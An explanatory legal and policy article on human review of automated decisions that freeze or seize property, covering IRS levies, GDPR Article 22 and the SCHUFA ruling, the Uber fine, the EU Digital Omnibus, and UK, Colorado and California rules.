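# Human Review of Automated Decisions as a Protection for Property Owners

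## What owners rely on when software enforces the law

Human review of automated decisions is the practice, and in many places the legal duty, of having a person approve or reconsider what a computer has decided about someone. An automated decision is one that software makes about a particular person or asset, using either fixed rules or a model that has learned from data. Authorities and companies use such decisions to assess debts, freeze accounts and seize assets. An enforcement action is any step that takes, blocks or burdens what someone owns. In a levy, for example, an authority takes money or property, often directly from a bank account, to satisfy a debt. Lawmakers often promise owners that a person will be involved in the process, but how much this protects them depends on when that person is involved and what he or she can do.

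An owner's right depends on other people's willingness to uphold it. Money in an account belongs to the depositor because the bank pays it out when the depositor asks, a court will order the bank to pay if it refuses, and officials will carry out the court's order. The same people can also act against the owner. When the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) serves a levy on a third party such as a bank, it "steps into the shoes of the taxpayer", according to *5.19.4 Enforcement Action* (2024), a chapter of the agency's staff manual. The bank then pays the agency out of the depositor's balance.

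Taking property used to require people at every step, and any of them might notice a mistake or refuse to continue. Some seizures still work this way. The IRS's *5.11.1 Background, Pre-Levy Actions, Restrictions on Levy & Post-Levy Actions* (2025) requires revenue officers, who work cases in the field, to decide on each levy individually. They weigh the debtor's finances, record and efforts to pay, and they should not levy if they have verified that it would cause economic hardship. In doing so, an officer may well learn that the debtor has moved or has already paid. If the agency's computers handle a debt from start to finish, no such officer may ever review it.

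### One debt, from bill to bank

Suppose an owner owes the IRS $3,000 and has $4,000 in the bank. The agency first assesses the tax, meaning that it records the amount as owed. Software can do this by checking a return against rules and records, though a person is involved if an auditor examined the return. A mistake at this point carries into the later steps. In Bloomberg Government's *IRS Modernizes Collection* (2025), Darren Guillot, who used to oversee IRS collection, describes two businesses whose returns included tax credits that the agency overlooked. Both were due refunds but got bills for substantial sums, with no right of appeal inside the agency, and soon began receiving collection notices.

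After the IRS assesses a tax, its computers mail the owner a bill, called the "notice and demand". If the owner does not pay within 10 days, a lien arises without further action by anyone at the agency. The lien is a legal claim on everything the owner has, as security for the debt.

The IRS then sends a final notice that warns of a levy and offers a hearing. In an example the IRS gives its officers, the notice goes out on March 1, and the owner has until March 31 to pay or request a hearing. The law allows a levy from April 1, but the agency waits until April 16 in case a request is still in the mail. Software can send the letter and count the days. If the owner requests a hearing, a person from the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals reviews the case, and the agency ordinarily may not levy unless the hearing upholds its plan. An owner who never sees the letter does not get this review.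 The IRS meets its duty by mailing the notice to the last known address, and if the letter comes back unclaimed, officers generally need not wait the extra 15 days.

The IRS pursues debts by letter and telephone through its Automated Collection System, which keeps a ranked list of places where the owner may have money. The software blocks a levy if the required notices have not gone out. An employee may pick the bank from the list and click a button to issue the levy, or the system may issue it automatically. The IRS's list of levies that need a manager's approval includes those on Social Security, retirement and other benefit income, but not those on ordinary bank accounts.

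The lack of human review for automated levies is deliberate. In 1998 Congress required a supervisor, where appropriate, to review an employee's decision to propose a levy. In *Systemic Levies ACS*, an IRS lawyer (Howe, 2002) advised that "totally automated" levies fell outside this rule because the agency's automated program already had sufficient safeguards. Cases that failed the program's criteria would go to an employee and then to a supervisor. No one would review the cases that passed, which is sensible if the data are right.

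If the levy reaches the bank by mail on April 20, the bank sets aside what is in the account that day and holds it for 21 calendar days. The IRS mails the owner a copy seven days after it writes to the bank, which leaves the owner about two weeks to call the agency and explain why it should release the levy. If no one at the IRS releases the levy by May 11, the bank must send $3,000, plus the interest it earned during the hold, on the next business day. If the account had held only $2,000, the bank would have sent all of it. Bank staff handle the transfer but cannot decide whether it happens.

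The process is shorter for some property. Under the IRS's *5.19.9 Automated Levy Programs* (2026), the agency sends an electronic file of tax debts, usually every two weeks, to 38 states and the District of Columbia. Each state matches the file against the income tax refunds it is about to pay and sends the IRS the money. If the IRS has not already sent the owner a hearing notice for that debt, it sends one after applying the money. Coded rules exclude people in bankruptcy or on an approved payment plan, but they let the program select accounts with a hardship code. By contrast, a manager approving a levy on a pension is instructed not to issue it if the agency has enough information to tell that it would cause hardship.

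Coded safeguards catch many errors, and a computer programmed to check for a missing notice will do so every time. But they do not catch everything. In an audit under its 2021 plan, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that some levies from the automated programs did not comply with legal requirements.

### Approval beforehand, review on request

The law can require human review in this chain in two ways. Prior approval requires a person to authorise an action before it takes effect, as when a manager must consent to a levy on Social Security. Review on request requires a person to reconsider an automated decision if the affected party asks, as in the hearing that the final notice offers.

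Prior approval puts a human in the loop, meaning that each decision needs a person's act before it takes effect. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) test for this by asking whether the process could produce a decision without the person. If it couldn't, the person is in the loop, and they call that person a gate. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become. They call a person who can stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself a switch. The bank's 21-day hold works as a switch because it gives people a limited time to step in, and the bank sends the money if nobody does.

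Prior approval and review on request have different weaknesses. Prior approval protects owners who are ill, abroad or afraid of official letters, because it does not depend on a complaint. But it takes staff time on every case, including the many in which nothing is wrong, and that encourages rubber-stamping, which means approving the machine's output without an examination that could have led to a refusal. Review on request takes staff time only when someone objects, but the owner must receive the notice, understand it and reply by the deadline. People in financial trouble are probably less likely than others to do all three.

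Approval does not necessarily protect owners better than review just because it comes earlier. Baum and Laux argue that a prepared overseer with real power to intervene can protect people better than a clerk who must click "approve" on everything. They apply this to Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because on their reading a perfunctory human could satisfy its wording about decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The tax hearing shows that review can also turn into approval. The levy goes ahead by default unless the owner asks for a hearing, but after a timely request it generally cannot go ahead without a person's ruling. A hearing after the money has been taken protects the owner less, because the owner must seek a refund and get by without the money in the meantime.

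### What the reviewer is for

The usual argument for human review is that it corrects errors. Guillot describes a government contractor that had claimed a pandemic-era payroll credit. The IRS sought the money back and missed the contractor's timely protest. The case moved to collection, and an automated program that intercepts federal payments took nearly $1 million of the contractor's income from defence contracts. The IRS eventually agreed that the levy was premature. Anyone who had compared the protest with the account would have seen the error immediately.

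Review also treats the owner as someone with a right to be heard. It is useful partly because owners often have facts the agency lacks. The IRS tells managers that its records may not be enough to establish hardship and that the taxpayer may need to supply more. But even an owner who loses has had a chance to answer, and a person has had to listen. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Levy/Seizure of Assets*, a guide from the office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers in difficulty, lists owners' options, which include asking for an employee's manager, going to Appeals and, if they requested a hearing in time, generally petitioning the US Tax Court.

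The remaining purpose of human review is to keep people able to refuse. An authority that needs thousands of officers to take property depends on their cooperation, and some of them will refuse an order that is cruel or unlawful. That check disappears when the authority needs only a data file and a matching program. Refusal matters even when the software is good. As programs grow more accurate, the case for human correction weakens, and reviewers may eventually add more mistakes than they remove. A well-designed form might also collect the owner's side of the story. But neither improvement lets anyone stop a seizure that the system carries out as designed. Refusal therefore matters more than correction to human command over enforcement, meaning people's ability to see what enforcement does, refuse it in a given case, and change the system that produces it. It also connects the subject to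 the wider worry that people could gradually lose influence over institutions as those institutions stop needing their work.

An officer who can refuse to collect a tax from a widow can also use that power to favour a friend, and voters who passed the tax law are entitled to have it collected. Coded rules do treat like cases alike, at least as the code describes them. Removing the power to refuse would prevent favouritism, but nobody could then stop collection in cases the rules got wrong. A better safeguard is to keep the reasons for each refusal on file and let someone else overturn it.

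### Four conditions of command

Human review gives people control over automated decisions only if the reviewer sees the case and can reject the action, a rejection stops the action, and repeated rejections lead to changes in the system.

A reviewer needs to see more than an unpaid balance to judge a case. Someone who had looked only at the contractor's account would have found a debt and approved the levy. The IRS rightly requires its field officers to check their mail, faxes and secure messages for hearing requests before they levy. Even with the full file, a reviewer may accept the computer's decision despite contrary evidence, a tendency known as automation bias.

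Automated enforcement can continue when the staff who could stop it are not at work. In past US government shutdowns, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) reported, levy notices went out because the IRS had programmed them into its computers before the closures began. Staff, including the head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, generally could not work on hardship cases. The 21-day bank holding period also kept running for levies issued in the weeks before a closure. Ahead of one shutdown, the Service warned that the officers who had issued such levies would probably not be at work to help. According to Guillot, most automated collection staff kept working during the long 2025 shutdown, and liens and levies continued.

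Whether a reviewer's refusal stops the action depends on how agencies pass decisions to one another. Federal contractors receive the levy and the notice of a hearing together, and asking for the hearing does not lift the levy. In the contractor's case, the IRS reversed itself too late to prevent the levy. The Treasury bureau that makes the payments then took weeks to acknowledge the reversal, and the refunds took months, partly because of the shutdown. The company survived on its reserves and credit.

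The last condition is the easiest to forget, because correcting a single case feels like success. An official who releases ten wrongful levies helps ten owners, but the rule that selected them will go on selecting others. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who can stop a decision before it takes effect from one who inspects past decisions and adjusts how the system makes future ones. Owners need both, and one person seldom does both jobs. An inspector general can find a pattern that no single case officer would see, but someone with authority over the software then has to change the system. Guillot, who does not oppose automated collection, thinks the payment-levy program, launched in 2000, may be due for another look at how it handles mistaken levies.

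Capable AI makes all four conditions harder to meet, since enforcement can grow in volume and complexity faster than the staff who check it. The IRS is already short of checkers. Cuts that began in February 2025 took more than a quarter of its workforce of 100,000 (Rogelberg, 2026, *'It's hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was'*). The agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount barely changed, while its chief argued for an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The inspector general considers the remaining headcount consistent with historical levels, but sees a problem in the speed of the cuts and the loss of many experienced employees (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*). Software has not simply replaced them, as audits brought in $3.5 billion less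 in fiscal 2025 (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). Unlike audits, however, levies can be issued without staff.

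## Which automated decisions give a right to a human

Removing the employee from the IRS's "totally automated" levies also removed the supervisor. Under European Union data protection law, by contrast, an owner gains a right because no person took part in the decision.

The right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It bars organisations from leaving a decision to software alone if the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly serious way. It has three exceptions, two of which include an express right to have a human step in. The article does not mention property, so it helps an owner only when a freeze or seizure meets its conditions.

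### A frozen account and a levy

Suppose a bank's fraud software locks a customer's account after an unusual transfer. The lock is a decision about her, and she cannot pay her rent until it ends. Recital 71 of the GDPR, one of the numbered passages that explain the law's articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a serious effect. Losing the use of money she already has is hardly less serious. But the length of the lock matters, and if she can lift it in five minutes by confirming the transfer on her phone, Article 22's right to human review probably does not apply.

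A levy is easier to classify. It has a legal effect, whatever the amount, because it ends the owner's claim on the bank for the sum taken.

Most disputes over Article 22 are about the word "solely". In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that token human involvement is not enough. The person overseeing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. So if an analyst sees a fraud alert and the customer's history, and may decline to lock the account, a human has made the decision and Article 22 does not apply. But the decision probably still counts as solely automated if the analyst just clicks "confirm" on a long queue of alerts.

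The IRS employee who picks a bank from a ranked list and clicks to issue the levy falls somewhere between the two. The GDPR does not ordinarily bind the IRS in American cases, but a European tax office could work the same way. Its levies would fall outside Article 22 only if the employee considered more than the list and was free not to levy. An outsider can seldom tell whether those conditions were met, because the owner gets the same letter either way. Even an employee with real authority may be prone to automation bias.

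Article 5(2) of the GDPR rightly puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which must be able to demonstrate that it complies. A bank that relies on its analyst's judgement should therefore have records of what the analyst saw and did. But this burden matters only once somebody asks whether the organisation complied. Customers can ask whether a decision was automated and how the system reached it, a right that the EU's Court of Justice strengthened in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

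### Three exceptions, two with a human attached

An organisation may leave a decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The bank in the example would probably rely on its contract, arguing that it cannot run accounts safely without locking suspicious ones at once. That is a decent argument at two in the morning, but it is weaker by the next afternoon, when staff are at work and the account is still locked. Under the 2018 guidelines, an automated decision is not "necessary" if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method.

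Consent would be a weaker basis for the bank. Under the GDPR it must be freely given, and a clause that every customer has to accept to open an account is unlikely to qualify. A customer can also withdraw consent at any time. Consent would not help with levies, since nobody consents to them.

Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it at least to let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A locked-out customer therefore gets a human reviewer only if she asks for one. The reviewer comes from the organisation that made the decision and need not be independent. The article does not rule out a review by the head of the fraud team.

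In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies without the person having to invoke it. A bank with no exception to rely on therefore breaks the law when its software locks the account, even if the customer never complains. She has to ask for human review only when an exception makes the automated decision lawful.

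### What a state can authorise

A tax authority will normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions the monitoring and prevention of fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a law may allow automated decisions. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people's rights and interests. But Article 22(3), which includes the right to human intervention in its list of minimum safeguards, covers only decisions based on contract or consent. On the text alone, a bank customer therefore has a stronger claim to human intervention than a taxpayer.

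*SCHUFA* narrows the gap because the Court, drawing on recital 71, included human intervention among the measures it expects an authorising law to provide. This gives an owner a good argument in court, though a weaker one than if the article itself mentioned human intervention.

Germany's tax code is one example of an authorising law. Since 2017, section 155(4) has let tax offices assess tax entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, such as the taxpayer writing something in the return's designated free-text field. This design is attractive because the taxpayer can bring in a person before the decision without contesting anything. However, it covers only the assessment, not the later seizure. For most other German authorities, section 35a of the administrative procedure act allows a fully automated decision only where a statute permits it and the law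 leaves the authority no discretion. Under that standard, software could apply a fixed rate but not judge whether a levy would cause hardship.

Legislators can also restrict the right itself. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law restrict the rights in Article 22 for certain purposes, including taxation and the enforcement of civil law claims. These purposes cover the two most common reasons for seizing money from a bank account, which are collecting taxes and collecting private debts. Any restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate, so a parliament could not give its tax office a blanket exemption.

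When police or prosecutors process personal data to deal with crime, Directive 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR. Its Article 11 requires any law that authorises solely automated decisions to provide at least a right to human intervention. A suspect whose account the police freeze by software can therefore rely on an explicit guarantee, whereas someone whose account the tax office empties by software has to argue from a recital and a judgment.

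### Owners who hold property through a company

The GDPR protects natural persons. Recital 14 excludes data about companies, including a company's name, legal form and contact details. If a bank's software locks the account of a bakery that trades as a limited company, the company has no Article 22 right, even if one woman owns all of it. If she is a sole trader, she has the right, although the software and the harm to the business may be the same.

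If the software locked the company's account because of the baker's personal credit history, it processed her data, and she could argue that the decision seriously affected her as well. This argument is plausible but uncertain, and it fails if the software looked only at the company's transactions. The defence contractor that the IRS levied prematurely would have had the same difficulty in Europe.

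Excluding companies makes sense in a privacy law, because companies have no private lives and multinationals can afford lawyers. But human review of a seizure protects against error, and software can misread a company's account as easily as a person's. Losing access to money also ruins small firms faster than people, because firms have wages to pay at the end of the month.

Other EU law extends a right to a human beyond natural persons. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, users of online platforms, including companies, can complain when a platform suspends their account or cuts off their earnings. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation requires platforms to give business users reasons for a suspension, but the European Commission has proposed to repeal it. The Council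 of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, would instead keep several of the regulation's articles indefinitely, but not the one on suspensions. Both laws cover platforms, so neither would help the bakery with its bank or its tax office.

### When the person only passes on a score

An organisation can split a decision in two so that nobody seems responsible for the automated part. The *SCHUFA* case concerned such a split. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the result to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined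 to act against the agency. The applicant challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored. On SCHUFA's account, the agency only calculated the score by machine, and the lender made the decision. Article 22 would then have applied to neither, since a person at the lender might have signed the refusal without knowing how the agency had reached the score. The Court reasoned that this narrower reading would let organisations get round the rule and leave the applicant with no one to ask for an explanation.

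The ruling could also apply to frozen accounts. Many banks buy fraud scores from outside suppliers. If a bank's staff lock almost every account whose score passes some threshold, the supplier may itself be making decisions under Article 22. Whether the ruling applies to levies is less clear, because its wording concerns contracts, and a tax office that ranks debtors with a score it bought is not making a contract with them. The Court's concern about evasion applies equally to the tax office, but a later court would have to extend the ruling to levies.

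The Court did not define "strongly". The answer was easy in this case because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score almost always led to a refused loan. In a harder case, the obvious evidence would be the override rate, meaning the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject. If staff depart from the score in one case out of a thousand, they are drawing on it strongly, whatever the written procedure. A rate of one in five would suggest that reviewers are using their own judgment. But the lender holds that figure, and neither the applicant nor the credit agency may be able to get it. The GDPR's burden of proof fits this situation poorly, because the agency has to account for how another firm uses the score.

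### Uber's automatic suspensions

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 comes from platform work. Nobody has measured the same thing for bank accounts or levies, but a driver locked out of an app and a customer locked out of an account are in similar positions, because software flags them for suspected fraud and they lose their income or access to their money.

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024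 for transferring their data outside the EU.

The new decision covers events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. The authority also found that software had suspended drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. It classified all these suspensions as automated decision-making because no human had intervened. Their effects were significant because drivers earned nothing while blocked.

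Uber intends to appeal the fine. The company denies that it ever automated a permanent deactivation, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It describes the fraud suspensions as usually brief, and says that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

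The dispute over permanent deactivations is factual, and the appeal may settle it. The figure of 126 gives Uber limited support because it covers only one ground in one of the five years and excludes fraud suspensions. A right to dispute a suspension also does not mean that a person took part in the decision to suspend. That right would matter if Uber could show that its contracts with drivers made automatic suspension necessary, because the GDPR would then require a way to contest the decision, among other safeguards.

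Uber's best argument is that the suspensions were brief, and that argument matters most for bank customers. The authority evidently thought that a temporary suspension could be serious enough to fall under Article 22. If the courts agree, banks will find it hard to argue that a fraud lock is exempt merely because it ends after a few days.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had looked at the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic. At least in the Netherlands, therefore, an organisation cannot rely on naming a human reviewer to take a case outside Article 22.

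The fine came about six years after the complaint. Although the prohibition may apply without anyone invoking it, it took an association and more than 170 drivers to get it enforced. The fine goes to the state, so drivers who want compensation for lost earnings must bring a separate claim. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action.

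### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The changes would become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text.

The Commission wanted to rewrite the right not to be subject to an automated decision as a statement that organisations may take such decisions when certain conditions hold. It also wanted to provide that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the rewriting would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that the new necessity test would significantly expand organisations' discretion.

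The rewording matters less than it seems to, because "not unless" and "only if" allow exactly the same decisions. Owners could still lose the reading in *SCHUFA*, under which automated decisions are forbidden by default and nobody has to invoke the ban. A court might well reach the same result from the new words, but it would have to justify it again.

The necessity test matters more in practice. Under the 2018 guidelines, the customer whose account stays locked into the afternoon can argue that the bank had staff available and did not need to leave the decision to software. With the Commission's change, that argument would no longer work. The bank could rely on its contract from the start and would have to provide a human only if she asked for one. A platform that suspends drivers automatically could then make the same argument as the bank.

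The Council's position on Article 22 shifted during 2026. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was the first draft from the Presidency, the member state that chairs the negotiations. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed it because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The second draft restored some of them. The Council of the EU's April note on that draft explains that the article is still structured as a prohibition with limited exemptions. However, Recital 38 now contains the Commission's looser idea of necessity.

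The third draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), followed on 21 May. Under its recital 38, an organisation may leave a decision to software even if a person could make it, though it should pick the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A human decision is no longer one of the alternatives to be considered.

Moving the change into a recital weakens it somewhat, because recitals influence how courts interpret a law but do not bind as its articles do. In Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), critics who wanted bolder reform complained that much of what remained of the GDPR changes had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. A recital is still useful to a bank's lawyers because it is part of the law's text, while the 2018 guidelines are only the regulators' opinion.

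The May draft also leaves the gap for taxpayers open. It restates the minimum safeguards, including human intervention, but still applies them only to decisions based on contract or consent. The drafters were revising the whole article and could have added decisions authorised by law in a few words. The draft leaves the directive on police and prosecutors to be adapted after the omnibus becomes law, so the firmer guarantee for suspects may also come up for revision.

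Another change in the May draft could affect owners who ask for a human. Under the GDPR, an organisation may already refuse requests, or charge for them, if it can prove that they are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The draft adds abusive intention as a ground, and its recital 35 mentions requests made deliberately to burden public authorities. This might affect a debtors' association that sends a thousand requests, but not an owner who sends one request about one levy.

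By June the governments were treating Article 22 as a minor item. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a Presidency note of 11 June, lists seventeen ways the fourth draft simplified the rules on data protection and cookies, none of which concerns automated decisions. Later that month, Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that it largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions.

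The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date on the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Press coverage concentrated on cookies and AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, judged that the Council wanted to make data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection. Neither White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, nor Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, mentions Article 22. The omission is consistent with a text that leaves the article's structure unchanged, but also with one that keeps the May recital, which is easy to overlook. Owners therefore cannot conclude from these summaries that the looser necessity test has gone.

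Cornelißen reports that Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027. The three institutions then have to negotiate, and the 2018 text and *SCHUFA* remain the law until they finish.

### Britain, Colorado and California

Three newer sets of rules outside the EU give people a right to a human on different terms.

| Rules | Who must ask for a person | Who has the burden of proof | What counts as human involvement |
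|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The person affected, whom the organisation must inform | The organisation | "Meaningful" involvement, taking account of how far profiling produced the decision |
| UK, crime and penalties | The person affected, or nobody if the authority withholds the safeguards | The authority | The same test, applied also to a later reconsideration |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The person affected, after an adverse decision | The company, once a person has seen the score | Looking at the score does not by itself make the decision independent of it |
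| California, from January 2027 | The consumer, by opting out or by appealing | The regulator or attorney general who brings the case | Understanding the output, analysing it with other information, and authority to change the decision |

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which lift the ban for most data. An organisation may now fully automate a serious decision without relying on a contract, a statute or consent, as long as it has some lawful basis for using the data and offers safeguards. A similar ban remains for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. Bank balances and tax debts don't count as sensitive data, so a British bank or tax office can normally automate a freeze or a levy completely.

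In exchange, British organisations have to tell people about the automated decisions they have taken. The EU's rules require an organisation to disclose that it uses automated decision-making, usually in a privacy notice that the customer accepted years earlier without reading. A British owner should learn that software took a particular decision about her, and can then make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also cover decisions authorised by statute, so a British taxpayer has an explicit right to a human, while a European taxpayer has to argue for one.

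Police forces and other authorities that deal with crime have parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which took full effect on the same day. These rules cover only decisions with an adverse effect, which a freeze plainly has. An authority may withhold the safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting an investigation, the enforcement of criminal penalties or national security. If it does, it must itself reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

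For property owners, this is the most interesting provision in either country, because the Act requires a review when the police secretly freeze an account, even though the account holder cannot ask for one. The protection is limited, since the reviewer works for the authority and hears only its side, there is no fixed deadline, and the money stays frozen in the meantime. But a duty to reconsider without a request would also suit ordinary levies, where the problem is often that a letter went to an old address.

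The weak point is the Act's definition of a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not explain "meaningful" beyond directing attention to profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, sets a fairly demanding standard in its guidance on AI. It expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available data, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Ministers can override that guidance by making regulations, subject to a vote in Parliament, that settle whether human involvement in a given type of case is meaningful. They could use this power to rule out token sign-offs, or to declare that a ten-second check is enough, in which case every owner whose case got one would lose the safeguards.

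To address token human involvement, the rules under Colorado's 2026 statute, SB 26-189, presume that a score influenced a decision if the person who decided had seen it. A loan officer who saw the score and then refused the loan may well have made up her own mind, but the company has to show that she did. Under *SCHUFA*, by contrast, somebody has to establish that the lender drew strongly on the score, using figures that only the lender has. Colorado's presumption spares the applicant that work, and it is realistic, since lenders presumably buy scores to inform their decisions.

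A presumption about scores has drawbacks. Under it, a conscientious officer who reads the whole file, including the score, initially faces the same suspicion as one who reads only the score. Companies might also respond by hiding scores from their staff. That would be good if the staff then judged each case on its merits, but not if software still chose which files reached them. A computer-ranked list can influence an employee who never sees a score, and the presumption may not cover that.

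California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from January 2027, have the most detailed definition of human involvement. All three elements in the table must be present. A clerk who understands the output and can overrule it does not count if they look at nothing else, and neither does one who studies the whole file but cannot change the result. The business must describe its system before using it, and consumers may opt out of it for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing and employment. An opt-out is more useful to an owner than an appeal because the owner can use it before the harm occurs.

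But a business can avoid the opt-out by letting consumers appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will surely prefer this, since only some of the people who lose will appeal. California's approach is then close to the European position on contracts, where software decides first and a person reviews the decision if asked.

The regulations also do not cover most of the cases in which software takes or blocks property. They apply to businesses, so state tax levies are outside their scope. The privacy statute behind them exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what a bank knows about its customers. Companies have no consumer rights under the statute. A Californian who does qualify cannot sue a business for ignoring a request for a human, because the statute lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.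 The state's privacy agency or attorney general would have to take up the case.

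## Laws that require a person to approve

Laws that require a person to approve a decision in advance bind the authority from the start, whereas most rights to human review under data protection law apply only if the owner asks. Legislators wrote many of these approval laws when only people could do the work. As software took over the work, legislators had to decide whether to keep requiring a person's approval, and for taxes they have mostly chosen not to.

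### Supervisors and tax penalties

The 1998 Act of Congress that required supervisors to review some levies also added section 6751(b) to the US tax code. The section bars the IRS from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined the penalty has personally approved it in writing. The penalty for negligently underpaying tax is 20% of the shortfall, and once the IRS has assessed it, it can collect the money by levy like any other tax debt.

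Congress wanted to stop agents from threatening penalties to win concessions. In a committee report that the Federal Register reprints in part, senators wrote that penalties should apply only where appropriate, not as a bargaining chip.

The rule drew little notice until 2017, when a federal appeals court in New York struck down a penalty in *Chai v. Commissioner* because the IRS had not shown that a supervisor had approved it. The statute sets no deadline for approval except the assessment. The court reasoned that approval means nothing unless the supervisor can still refuse. In most disputes over unpaid tax, the supervisor loses that power when the IRS issues a notice of deficiency, the letter that states the extra tax and gives the taxpayer 90 days to petition the US Tax Court. If the taxpayer petitions, the Tax Court decides the amount. Otherwise, the IRS must assess the amount in the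 letter.

The Tax Court then set an earlier deadline, requiring from 2020 that a supervisor approve a penalty before the IRS formally told the taxpayer about it. *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), written by government lawyers, describes the case of Stanley and Zmira Battat. In 2011 an agent found that the couple had underpaid by more than $1.7 million and wrote to them proposing the 20% penalty. Her acting supervisor approved it ten days later, more than four months before the notice of deficiency. Because the approval came after the letter, the couple won a ruling against the penalty in 2021. The appeals court for their region then rejected the Tax Court's deadline in another case, and the Battats lost.

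Five appeals courts now accept a supervisor's approval at any time before the IRS assesses the penalty or the supervisor loses the power to refuse it, whichever comes first. The Supreme Court declined in April 2026 to hear a Texas physician's challenge to that reading, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval* (2026).

The later deadline weakens the protection Congress intended. An agent can put an unapproved penalty in a letter, and the taxpayer may concede something to get it dropped before any supervisor knows about it. The IRS's current regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), include an example in which a supervisor's approval is valid even though the taxpayer has already signed an agreement to pay the penalty.

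The government responds that agents who expect a review have less reason to propose penalties they can't defend. The IRS also observed that nobody who commented on the draft regulations gave a specific example of an agent using the threat of a penalty to bargain. The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because a threat that works ends the dispute, which then seldom reaches a court.

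Courts also decline to examine how carefully the supervisor reviewed the penalty. Computer Sciences Corporation, a technology company, faced a penalty of about $45.6 million over a transaction that produced a large tax loss. The supervisor signed the agent's proposal on the day he received it and approved the penalty three more times over the next two months. The company argued that he had never considered its main defence. According to The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written-supervisory-approval requirement for penalty*, the Tax Court held in 2025 that the section requires written approval but no particular depth of review. A European court applying Article 22 would ask whether the supervisor's part was more than symbolic.

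The Tax Court's restraint was reasonable because the company could contest the penalty itself before a judge, which protects it better than an inquiry into how one official reviewed the penalty. The court also found that the file showed adequate reasoning. But an owner facing a $2,000 penalty may not go to court, and the supervisor's review may then be the only second opinion she gets.

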